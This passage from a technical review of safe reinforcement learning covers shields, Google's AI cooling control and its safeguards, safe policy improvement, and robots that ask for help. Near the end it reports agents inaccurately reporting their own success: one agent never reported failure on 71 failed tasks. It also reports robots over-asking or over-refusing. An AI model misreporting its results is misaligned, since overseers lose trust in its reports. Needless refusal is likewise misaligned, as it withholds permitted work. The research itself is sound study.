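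Suppose the road is icy and a braking command can leave the speed unchanged. At v = 3 and d = 5, the shield correctly requires braking. If the brakes fail once, the car is at distance 2, still at speed 3, and can no longer stop. A more cautious model could let the environment cancel one braking command. The car would then need a distance of v(v+1)/2 to stop, so at v = 3 it would already have to brake at d = 7. But if the model lets the brakes fail any number of times, no moving car is safe and no shield is possible.

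### Accepting a small risk

Probabilistic shields address this by allowing a small risk. The review describes a common version, which allows an action if the probability of a violation within a set number of steps stays below a threshold, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. These risks add up, so an agent that takes an acceptable risk at every step can still exceed the limit over the whole run. The same is true of the shield in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), which keeps the next state safe with probability at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.001, that alone guarantees only a 37% chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps.

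Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that no shield can guarantee a limit on total risk and also leave every safe policy alone. In their argument, a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal one, and the rule allows a 50% chance of death. A policy that takes the fatal door in only one of the rooms obeys the rule, but a policy that takes it in both always kills the agent. The shield's decision depends only on the room the agent is in, so to guarantee the limit it has to block the fatal door in at least one room. This interferes with the policy that takes the fatal door only in that room, even though that policy was within the limit.

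The researchers therefore settle for shields that cannot allow any more policies without exceeding the risk limit. One version starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it permits more of what the agent proposed if the total risk stays within the limit. Another does the same from logs. They tested both on a simulated delivery drone whose policy ignored safety, with the probability of a crash limited to 20%.

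| Shield | Probability of a crash | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Safest actions only | 0% | 20.7% |
| Blocks large increases in risk at any one step | 24.0% | 100% |
| Extended after each episode | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Extended from logs | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The gain depends on the agent. When a drone chose its actions at random, the two new shields allowed 72.2% of them, no more than the strictest shield did.

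### Learning the probabilities

A probabilistic shield relies on probabilities that usually have to be estimated from data. If an action has caused no accident in 100 trials, the simplest estimate of its risk is zero, but a 95% confidence interval runs up to 3.6%. *Robust* shields assume the worst value in the interval. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to agents that learn from a fixed set of past data.

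Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared simple and robust estimates in three simulated environments, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields built on simple estimates often missed the required safety level when data were scarce or moderate. Robust shields met it throughout, but their agents earned less reward until more data were available. In one version of Pacman, the smallest samples were not enough to build a robust shield. Each safety figure comes from only three training runs with 15 test episodes each, so the mathematical proof is stronger evidence here than the measurements.

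In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities while the agent trains and rebuild the shield every 1,000 episodes. In one task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a risky one with a higher reward. Without a shield, it learned to take the risky road despite a penalty for violations. Its reward was 9.57, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With the shield, its reward was 5.12 and no episodes were unsafe.

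A second task rewards an agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. The unshielded agent earned 30.35 and crashed in 99.2% of episodes. A shield that had the true probabilities cut the crash rate to 4.5%, with a reward of 19.86. The learned shield cut it to 3.9%, but the reward fell to 8.27. Not knowing the environment therefore reduced the reward by more than half, with only slightly fewer crashes.

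One problem is that a cautious shield blocks unfamiliar actions as well as dangerous ones, so the estimates for the unfamiliar actions never improve. To avoid this, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of training steps and take a random action. That helped in two of the five environments, where agents limited to the actions the shield allowed missed better routes. But the shield then no longer covers all of training, and that coverage was a large part of its original appeal.

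The shield also has to look far enough ahead. On the two roads, which are 100 steps long, 40.1% of episodes were unsafe with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the same as without a shield. Near the gravity well, extending the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 cut unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also cut the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

Long lookaheads take a lot of computation in large environments. Designers can shrink the model by dropping features that do not affect safety, such as a drone's destination. According to the review, current methods can handle up to billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Designers can also search only a limited number of steps ahead from the current state. In 2021, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues did this for Atari games, using the game emulator as the model. They wrote 42 safety rules for 31 games, and the best agents of the time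 broke most of them. The shield made the agents safer overall.

An emulator is an exact copy of the agent's world, but a robot on a street has no such copy. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a toolkit that automatically generates the model for small grid worlds, so users don't have to write or even inspect it. For physical systems, someone still has to decide what the model leaves out.

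### Taking the shield away

Alshiekh and colleagues accept that an agent that has never experienced the consequences of a dangerous action may never learn to avoid it. If the agent receives the reward for the safe action the shield substitutes, it has no reason to stop proposing unsafe ones. Penalizing unsafe proposals doesn't guarantee that it will stop either. They say the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

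*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) also warns that an agent can become dependent on its filter, but does not consider this a problem as long as the filter stays in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) makes use of the dependence. Robots learning a competitive game train with the same filter they will have when they compete, so they learn tactics that avoid triggering it. An agent that rarely needs correcting also faces fewer of the awkward interruptions a filter can cause.

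An agent does not always come to depend on its shield. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, agents still behaved usefully after the researchers removed the mask, although that mask blocked invalid moves, not dangerous ones. Penalizing an agent for proposing unsafe actions can also teach it to avoid them, as it did in the pole-balancing experiment by Phan and colleagues.

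Permanent shielding is reasonable for a machine that cannot run without its shield. It is less reassuring when the model may be wrong, because the shield can then let through an action that the agent has never learned to avoid. Developers can estimate this risk by running the trained agent in simulation without its shield and counting the violations.

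## Google's cooling plants: departing from past practice only where the data allow

A shield needs a model of its environment, and nobody has an exact model of a large cooling plant. But the operators have a working control program and records of what happened while it ran. A learning system can follow that program by default and depart from it only where the records support a change. Google applied part of this idea when it let AI control the cooling in its data centres. The underlying theory, *safe policy improvement*, is meant to guarantee that a policy learned from records will be no worse than the policy that produced them.

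### From advice to direct control

Servers give off a lot of heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers carry away. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for this equipment, and human operators checked the recommendations and carried them out. According to DeepMind's account, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the operators learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the load over more machines. But they found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort, and asked whether it could achieve similar energy savings without them.

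By August 2018, the system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system then chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfied its safety limits. Humans no longer approved each decision, so other safeguards had to catch mistakes, and Gamble and Gao list eight of them.

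| Safeguard | How it works |
|---|---|
| Confidence estimate | The system estimates how sure it is that each possible action is good, and discards those with low confidence. |
| Two checks on every action | The AI system checks its choice against limits set by the operators. The plant's local control system then checks it against its own limits. |
| Continuous monitoring | A monitor looks for violations of the safety limits. |
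| Automatic failover | After a violation, the plant switches to a neutral state. |
| Smooth transfer | The handover avoids sudden changes to the equipment. |
| Constant communication | The AI system, which runs in the cloud, stays in contact with the plant. |
| Ordinary control rules | The plant's existing rules take over whenever AI control ends. |
| Human override | Operators can end AI control at any time, and their commands take precedence. |

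A neural network predicts results for any combination of settings, including those that nobody has tried. Without the confidence estimate, the system would tend to pick whichever untested combination had the most over-optimistic prediction. The local check covers a different problem, since it still works if the cloud software is faulty.

The automatic failover happens after a violation, whereas the monitor on an aircraft has to switch to the backup before one. A cooling plant can usually wait because large volumes of water and air warm up slowly.

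At launch, the system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the data centres had used historically. Over nine months, the improvement grew to around 30%, while the number of training examples rose from about 12 million to more than 80 million. In winter, for example, the system learned to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Gamble and Gao attribute the growing savings to the additional data. Because they measure savings against the plants' past performance, changes in equipment or workload could also have contributed.

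Google and DeepMind kept the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some energy savings for safety and reliability. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Gamble and Gao do not say how much more energy the system could have saved without the restriction, or how often any of the safeguards took effect.

### Trials in two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later system in much more detail. Researchers at DeepMind and Google worked with Trane, a provider of building management systems, to cool a university campus and a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. Their controller, BCOOLER, used an algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centres. The fallback was each plant's existing control program, a set of hand-written rules for switching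 machines on and choosing target temperatures.

The engineers wrote 59 limits on the settings, such as the lowest and highest target temperature for a chiller, which BCOOLER could check exactly before it acted. They wrote another 24 limits on the results, such as a maximum temperature for the water leaving the plant. Results also depend on the weather and on how many people are in the building, so BCOOLER could only predict whether it would meet these limits. The building managers tolerated small violations of them.

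Every five minutes, BCOOLER went through the following steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all 59 limits on settings.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the 24 limited results over the next 15 minutes. The networks had the same design and the same training data, but started from different random weights.
3. BCOOLER added the spread of the ten predictions (their standard deviation) to the average, and discarded any combination that then exceeded a limit.
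4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again after adding the spread. In 5% of decisions, it tried a promising but uncertain combination in order to collect data.
5. If no combination remained, the existing control program took over.

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F. For one combination of settings, the networks predict 44.2°F on average with a spread of 0.3. BCOOLER adds the spread to the average, gets 44.5°F, and keeps the combination. For another, they predict 43.9°F with a spread of 1.5, which adds up to 45.4°F, so BCOOLER discards it even though its average is lower. The networks should agree more closely about settings that are common in the records than about rare ones, so the limit is in effect stricter where there is less data.

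The existing program also took over if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, and staff at either company could switch BCOOLER off if they disliked its recommendations.

To measure the savings, the researchers let BCOOLER and the existing program control each plant on alternate days for three months. They ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and similar demand for cooling. This is a fairer comparison than the one with past performance in the data centres. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building, and it met the limits on results about as often as the existing program. The engineers had tuned the existing program beforehand, so savings at an ordinary plant might be larger. BCOOLER saved less on hot days with high demand, when the machines ran near full capacity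 and left it fewer choices.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these trials as two field experiments, not as a broad and lasting rollout. It also does not treat Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it is more than predictive control. Luo and colleagues describe the data-centre algorithm as similar to their own, which they call reinforcement learning. Whether the system is called reinforcement learning makes little difference to its safeguards, but they are hard to assess because few details have been published. In its January issue, Data Centre Magazine (2026) credits Google's system with a 40% cut in cooling energy, but that figure dates from 2016, when people still carried out the system's recommendations.

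### What went wrong in the buildings

Some of the limits were too tight. The building managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance as a formula. Some limits conflicted, so no combination of settings satisfied them all. Others ruled out settings that the existing program used without trouble. The engineers found these by regularly comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the existing program, which was also the fallback, and then worked with Trane to relax the limits.

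A more serious problem was that many settings hardly varied in the historical data, because the existing program always responded to the same conditions in the same way. The networks could predict energy use well from the weather and demand alone, and their predictions often did not change at all when the settings changed. Such a network scores well on ordinary accuracy tests but is useless for choosing settings.

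The researchers detected this by varying one setting at a time and checking whether the predictions changed as engineers would expect. For example, running two chillers at low demand should take more energy than running one. To fix the problem, they gave the networks only 50 of the 176 available measurements and trained them only on data from periods when BCOOLER was in control. They left out the existing program's data even though there was about ten times as much of it.

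This also shows a weakness in using disagreement to measure uncertainty. Ten networks that all ignore a setting will agree about its effects however few records there are, so the spread of their predictions would be small where it should be large.

BCOOLER was also poorly suited to deciding how many chillers to run. A chiller was not supposed to switch on or off more than once every two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The engineers therefore wrote fixed rules for this decision instead of leaving it to the networks.

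Faulty sensors caused further trouble. At one plant, the sensors inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the sensor on the shared pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. BCOOLER learned to set the chillers to 47°F, which brought the pipe sensor's reading to 45°F. That correction is sensible if the pipe sensor is accurate, but if it has drifted, BCOOLER would learn to let the water get too warm.

Luo and colleagues could not test which of their measures were necessary. Each comparison would have taken weeks or months of running two versions side by side, because the weather and demand kept changing. The trials are good evidence that the whole arrangement can save energy, but much weaker evidence for any single part of it.

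### Copying the old policy where records are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, study a simpler version of the problem where they can prove a guarantee. A program receives a fixed set of records and the old policy that produced them, and has to find a better policy without trying anything out. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in each state and copies the old policy wherever the count is too low.

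Let n(x,a) be the number of times that the records show action a in state x. Let π_old(a|x) be the probability that the old policy takes this action in this state, and π_new(a|x) the same for the new policy. The designer chooses a threshold N, and the new policy has to satisfy

π_new(a|x) = π_old(a|x) whenever n(x,a) < N

The program may optimise among actions with enough records. In each state, it adds up the old probabilities of those actions and gives the total to the one with the highest estimated value.

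Suppose a cooling plant can run one chiller or two, and N is 50. In both situations below, the records suggest that one chiller would use less energy.

| Situation | Action | Times recorded | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild evening | One chiller | 200 | 20% | 100% |
| Mild evening | Two chillers | 800 | 80% | 0% |
| Hot afternoon | One chiller | 30 | 20% | 20% |
| Hot afternoon | Two chillers | 120 | 80% | 80% |

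On mild evenings both actions have enough records, so the new policy always runs one chiller. On hot afternoons there are only 30 records of running one chiller, so the probability of doing that has to stay at 20%. Because there are only two actions, this also fixes the probability of running two chillers at 80%, even though that action has plenty of records.

More actions leave more freedom. Laroche and colleagues give an example with four.

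| Estimated value | Enough records? | Old probability | SPIBB | Relaxed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The action with an estimated value of 4 looks best, but its estimate rests on few records and may be due to luck, so SPIBB does not choose it more often than past practice did. The relaxed version in the last column can lower the probability of a poorly recorded action but not raise it, so it can drop the action that looks worst.

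SPIBB also cannot learn anything from a completely predictable old policy. If the existing program always runs two chillers on hot afternoons, there are no records of running one, so the new policy will never run one either. The same lack of variety made BCOOLER's networks ignore the settings, whereas SPIBB keeps the old policy.

### The guarantee

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the old one by at most

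ζ = (4V/(1−γ)) × √[(2/N) × ln(2·S·A·2^S/δ)] − Δ

Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and V is the largest total reward any policy could earn or lose. As before, γ gives later rewards less weight. Δ is the improvement the program predicts from the records.

The first term allows for errors in the estimates. It is inversely proportional to the square root of N, so quadrupling the threshold halves it. But with a higher threshold, the new policy must copy the old one in more places, which leaves less room for improvement. Earlier guarantees of this kind required enough records of every action in every state, while SPIBB requires them only where the new policy departs from the old one.

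The guarantee depends on the environment behaving as it did when the records were made, which is only roughly true at a cooling plant. Luo and colleagues note that chillers lose efficiency over months or years as dirt and scale build up, and regain it as soon as someone cleans them. A count of 1,000 records may therefore mean little if most of them predate the cleaning.

### Average and worst-case results

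Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid of 25 squares, where an agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one. The agent moved in the direction it chose only 75% of the time. The old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They generated new records and trained new policies 100,000 times, then measured the average score over all runs and over the worst 1%.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which relies on the records everywhere, beat the old policy on average. But in its worst 1% of runs it performed far worse than the old policy, sometimes even with very large sets of records. The old policy took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the records, and a single lucky outcome could make a bad action look excellent. SPIBB stayed at or above the old policy in its worst 1% of runs, except for slight losses when N was low and the records covered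 only ten attempts. The relaxed version did better still, although the guarantee does not cover it.

The benefit depended on how good the old policy was. On randomly generated problems with a very good old policy, only the two versions of SPIBB avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs. When the old policy was poor, ordinary reinforcement learning did better than SPIBB on average and in the worst cases, because almost any change was an improvement. SPIBB matched it only when it had more records.

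Another experiment used a simulated helicopter, with a neural network to estimate the value of each action. Without SPIBB, the trained network flew worse than the old policy on average, and its worst 10% of runs received the lowest possible score. With SPIBB, its average was better than the old policy's at every threshold of 1 or more, and its worst 10% of runs were also better than the old policy's at thresholds of 8 or more.

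### How many records are enough

These thresholds are far too low for the guarantee to mean anything. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) calculated the threshold the guarantee requires in a toy problem with 25 states and five actions. A person in a boat earns more reward the closer they stay to a waterfall, but has to start again after going over it. Scores range from 0 to 80, and the old policy scores about 30. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the new policy scores at most 8 points below the old one, N has to be about two million, whereas the threshold that worked best in practice was 7.

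With N = 7, the formula gives a possible loss of more than 4,000 points on a scale that ends at 80. The proof has to cover every environment with 25 states, including ones where any action can lead to any state and small errors accumulate over a long time. Most real environments are less difficult, so a much lower threshold can work well, but the proof then gives no useful guarantee.

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) lowers the required N by treating each uncertain step as a series of steps with only two possible outcomes, which are easier to estimate. This changes only the proof, not the algorithm. N now grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. In the paper's example with 100 states, the original formula gives about 100 million records for each action in each state. The new method still needs more than 10 million, which the paper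 calls infeasible in practice.

Another approach replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) let the new policy change a little where there are few records and more where there are many. They described the method as provably safe, but Scholl and colleagues later showed that the proof relied on an assumption that does not hold in general, and produced a corrected version. On the boat problem, that version needed a million recorded steps to raise the average of its worst 1% of runs from 29.5, the old policy's score, to 35.4. Even with that much data, it guaranteed a score of only 21.5.

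In practice, designers choose N by trial and error. This is easy in a simulation, where Scholl and colleagues could calculate every policy's true score. But the method is meant for designers who have only records, and they cannot calculate those scores. A low threshold is still a useful precaution against drawing conclusions from one or two observations, but it is supported by experiments on small problems, not by the theorem.

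### When no state occurs twice

Counting works on a grid with 25 squares. But BCOOLER's description of a plant contained 50 measurements, and the same combination of values may never occur twice. Every count would then be one or zero, and SPIBB would copy the old policy everywhere.

For the helicopter, Laroche and colleagues counted similar states as well as identical ones. A record of the same action counts in full if it comes from the same state, and counts for less the further its state is from the current one. This method requires someone to decide what counts as similar. Distance makes sense for a helicopter's position and speed, but two cooling plants with nearly identical readings may behave very differently if one has a blocked pipe. The disagreement among BCOOLER's networks serves the same purpose without a measure of distance, but it can miss a mistake that all the networks make.

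Wienhöft and colleagues mention a later version of SPIBB that uses tree search, which looks ahead from the current state so the program need not work out a policy for every state in advance. They also say that many newer methods for learning from records can handle large problems but often do not address whether the result reliably improves on the old policy.

Sometimes the old policy is unknown, for instance because the records come from people who used their own judgement. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) estimate the old policy from the same records and prove that a guarantee is still possible. In their experiments, using the estimate reduced performance only slightly compared with knowing the old policy exactly.

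### When the existing practice is poor

Copying the old policy is a good fallback only if the old policy is good. SPIBB guarantees that the new policy will not be much worse than the old one, so if the old one wastes energy or harms people, the new one may too. Rare situations are a particular concern because there are few records of them, and the people who wrote the old rules probably had little experience of them either. The relaxed version helps a little because it can drop an action that looks bad, but it still cannot choose a better action more often than the old policy did until there are enough records of that action.

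The only way to get those records is to try something different. BCOOLER did so in 5% of its decisions, but it tried only actions that had passed its safety limits, whereas the agents of Brorholt and colleagues ignored their shield on 5% of training steps. Collecting records this way is slow, because with one decision every five minutes, 5% comes to about 14 experiments in a full day of AI control. Those experiments are spread over 12 settings and limited to that day's weather.

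## Robots that ask when they are unsure

A household robot may be told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter. Unlike a cooling plant, it has no old control program to fall back on, but the person who gave the instruction is usually close enough to ask. Medical software similarly escalates when it refers a patient to a doctor. Every question takes someone's time, so the robot needs a rule for when to ask.

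### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the robot's best guess is right with probability p, and count the cost of a mistake as 1. Acting on the guess then costs 1 − p on average. If a question costs c and always settles the matter, the robot should act only when 1 − p is no more than c, which means

p ≥ 1 − c

This is Chow's rule, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) credits to a 1970 paper by Chow. If answering the robot takes a person 1 minute and a mistake takes 20 minutes to put right, c is 0.05, and the robot should act only if it is at least 95% likely to be right. If the mistake would ruin a microwave, a loss equal to 500 minutes of work, c falls to 0.002 and the robot should act only if it is at least 99.8% likely to be right. The value of c can differ from case to case, as it does in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023),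 so a robot could be quicker to ask about metal bowls than about apples.

A robot may still be unsure after asking a question. The robot in *MIGU* (2026) may ask one yes-or-no question, for example about an object's colour, and does so only when asking has a higher expected value than acting at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the user wants the red cup and a 25% chance for each of two blue cups. Choosing the red cup at once succeeds half the time. Asking "Is it the red one?" first raises the chance of success to only 75%, because after a "no" the robot still has to guess between the blue cups.

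The larger difficulty is estimating p. Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that knowing them exactly is impossible in practice.

### KnowNo's threshold

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, describe a system that does without the true probabilities. KnowNo, developed at Princeton and Google DeepMind, uses a language model to plan and works as follows:

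1. The model receives the instruction, a description of what the robot sees and a few worked examples. It writes four possible next steps, A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right. The probability it gives each letter is that option's score.
3. The program keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
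4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks one of the remaining options or stops the robot if the right one is missing.

The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns scores of unknown quality into sets of answers with a known error rate. The researchers first collect N calibration examples, situations for which they know the right option. Let f(x,y) be the model's score for option y in situation x. For each example, they calculate

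κᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ,yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the right option, so κ is large when the model gave the right option a low score. They choose an acceptable error rate ε, sort the values of κ from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (N+1)(1−ε), rounded up. Call it q. In a new situation, the program keeps the set

C(x) = all options y with f(x,y) ≥ 1 − q

and the method guarantees that

P(the right option is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε

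For example, the model might give the right options in nine examples scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. With an ε of 0.2, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-smallest κ is 0.70, so the threshold is 0.30. If the model now scores the plastic bowl at 0.55 and the metal bowl at 0.35, both remain and the robot asks. If it scores them at 0.90 and 0.04, only the plastic bowl remains, and the robot puts it in the microwave.

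The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new situation comes from the same source as the nine examples, the score of its right option is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. The threshold excludes that option only if its score is one of the two lowest, which happens 20% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the scores are inaccurate, but a poor model lowers the threshold, so more options pass and the robot asks more often.

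The 80% is an average over all the sets of nine examples that the researchers might have collected, and the true rate for a single set can be lower. There is a 1% chance that it is below about 46%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and a slightly stricter threshold, so that they could be 99% sure of meeting the target with the set they had. Labelling the examples took them 1.5 to 4 hours.

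For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on whole tasks, using the lowest score that any correct step in each task received. The guarantee then covers the entire task, so the risk does not build up from step to step as it can with a probabilistic shield.

### What the questions bought

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls in response to vague instructions, such as to move "a few blocks". KnowNo came closer overall to the 85% target than the five alternatives. The researchers then tested real robots on sorting toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences and on handling objects in an office kitchen. They compared KnowNo with a robot that never asked and with Simple Set, which adds options from the highest score down until the scores sum to a chosen total. For a fair comparison, they tuned Simple Set to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo.

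| Task and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Food, 75% | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Food, 75% | Never asks | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, 85% | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen, 85% | Never asks | 62% | 51% | never |

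KnowNo reduced the rate of asking for help by 14 percentage points in both tasks, but it still asked often. In the kitchen, the robot that never asked chose the wrong plan in 38% of trials, while KnowNo asked in 67%. So in at least 29% of trials, KnowNo probably asked for help when the robot's first choice was right. These are false blocks, but the researchers had made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so a robot in an ordinary kitchen might ask less.

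KnowNo also treats all errors alike. The user sets a success rate but does not specify how serious each mistake would be, so the 15% of errors allowed in the kitchen could include putting the metal bowl in the microwave.

The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, below the 85% target, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops that assumption. Its system samples several possible movements and predicts the result of each. A model that handles both images and text then chooses among descriptions of the results, with "none of the above" as another option. If several movements pass a conformal threshold, the robot asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to take over and uses the demonstration to improve its control.

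### When the situations change

The argument about rank requires new situations to be *exchangeable* with the calibration examples, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose 95% of a robot's situations are familiar, and the right option passes the threshold in 88% of those but in only 28% of the unfamiliar ones. The average is 85%, so the robot meets its target while failing in most of the situations where it is least competent. If it moves to a home where 30% of situations are unfamiliar, the average drops to 70%, and the method does not flag the change.

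Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, measured such failures on multiple-choice exam questions. They calibrated 16 open models on one of 17 subjects and tested them on another, with a target of 90%. Every model fell well below the target on some pairs of subjects, and several fell below it on more than half.

Their remedy gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new questions. It raised coverage (the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer) most where the shortfall was worst, and the sets grew only modestly. However, it needs a batch of questions from the new subject to set the weights. A company moving its robots into hospitals could collect such a batch, but a robot meeting its first strange object would not have one.

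Coverage can fall even when the situations stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained models fixed and varied two settings that operators often adjust. Numerical precision affects how much memory a model needs, and temperature controls how strongly it favours its top answer. In one test with eight small models and a 90% target, coverage was 90.2% when calibration and use had the same settings. With different settings it averaged 63.9%, and the worst result was 50.8%. Other combinations did little harm or made the sets larger than necessary. Operators can protect themselves by calibrating separately for every combination they might use and applying the most cautious threshold, but the robot will then ask more questions.

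A change of conditions does not always break the guarantee. In *CoFineLLM* (2025), researchers gave a robot's planning model extra training to make its answer sets smaller, then calibrated it on one range of missions and tested it on another. Coverage stayed at the target, and the robot asked for help about 49% less than with a comparison method. Lin and colleagues' analysis suggests that results differ so much because the guarantee depends on how far the change alters the scores of right answers, and a situation can look very different without altering them. An operator can check this only by collecting right answers from the new conditions.

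### Whether models can tell when they will fail

In KnowNo, a separate program applies the threshold, so the model does not decide whether to ask. Instructing a model to ask when it is unsure is simpler, but that safeguard depends entirely on how well the model judges its own competence.

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested robot planners on 6,069 instructions they should not carry out as given, such as fetching a rubber duck that isn't there or putting a keyboard inside a cup. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39.0%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, held back on 16.5%, but better prompts raised that to 93.6%. The benchmark contains only instructions that call for holding back, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. The improvement is progress only if the robot still follows sensible instructions when given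 the same prompts.

Coding agents allow a more direct test because researchers can compare predicted with actual success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. A second copy of each model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. The last column below gives the probability that a correct solution received a higher estimate than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

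| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The inflated estimates are the easier problem to fix. With records of past results, a standard statistical correction made GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate almost exactly match its success rate. But the correction doesn't change how the estimates rank good solutions against bad ones. With a ranking score of 0.58, any threshold low enough to let most good solutions through will also let most bad ones through. Conformal prediction has the same limitation. When scores barely separate right from wrong, it keeps its guarantee by making the system ask nearly every time.

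Overconfident models also make poor decisions, even when they otherwise reason sensibly. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They picked the tasks so that each model could solve about half. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half of the contracts and made more money, although it had become no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

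More capable AI systems are not reliably better at judging their own success. In *Blind Spots* (2026), GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate on command-line tasks by 13 percentage points, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. But in *CURA* (2026), the weaker of two computer-operating agents solved 113 of 361 tasks and reported failure 142 times. The stronger agent solved 290 and never reported failure, so a person relying on its reports would have had no warning about the other 71.

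Training may help a robot recognize when it is likely to fail. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for stating, at every step of a simulated household task, a confidence that matched the eventual outcome. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. It could often recognize from the first step tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which a robot would need to do to stop halfway and ask.

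### Asking before an irreversible mistake

A model that is confidently wrong will not ask for help, and some mistakes leave it no chance to learn from them. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying them cannot choose safely, but it could ask someone who knows which is which.

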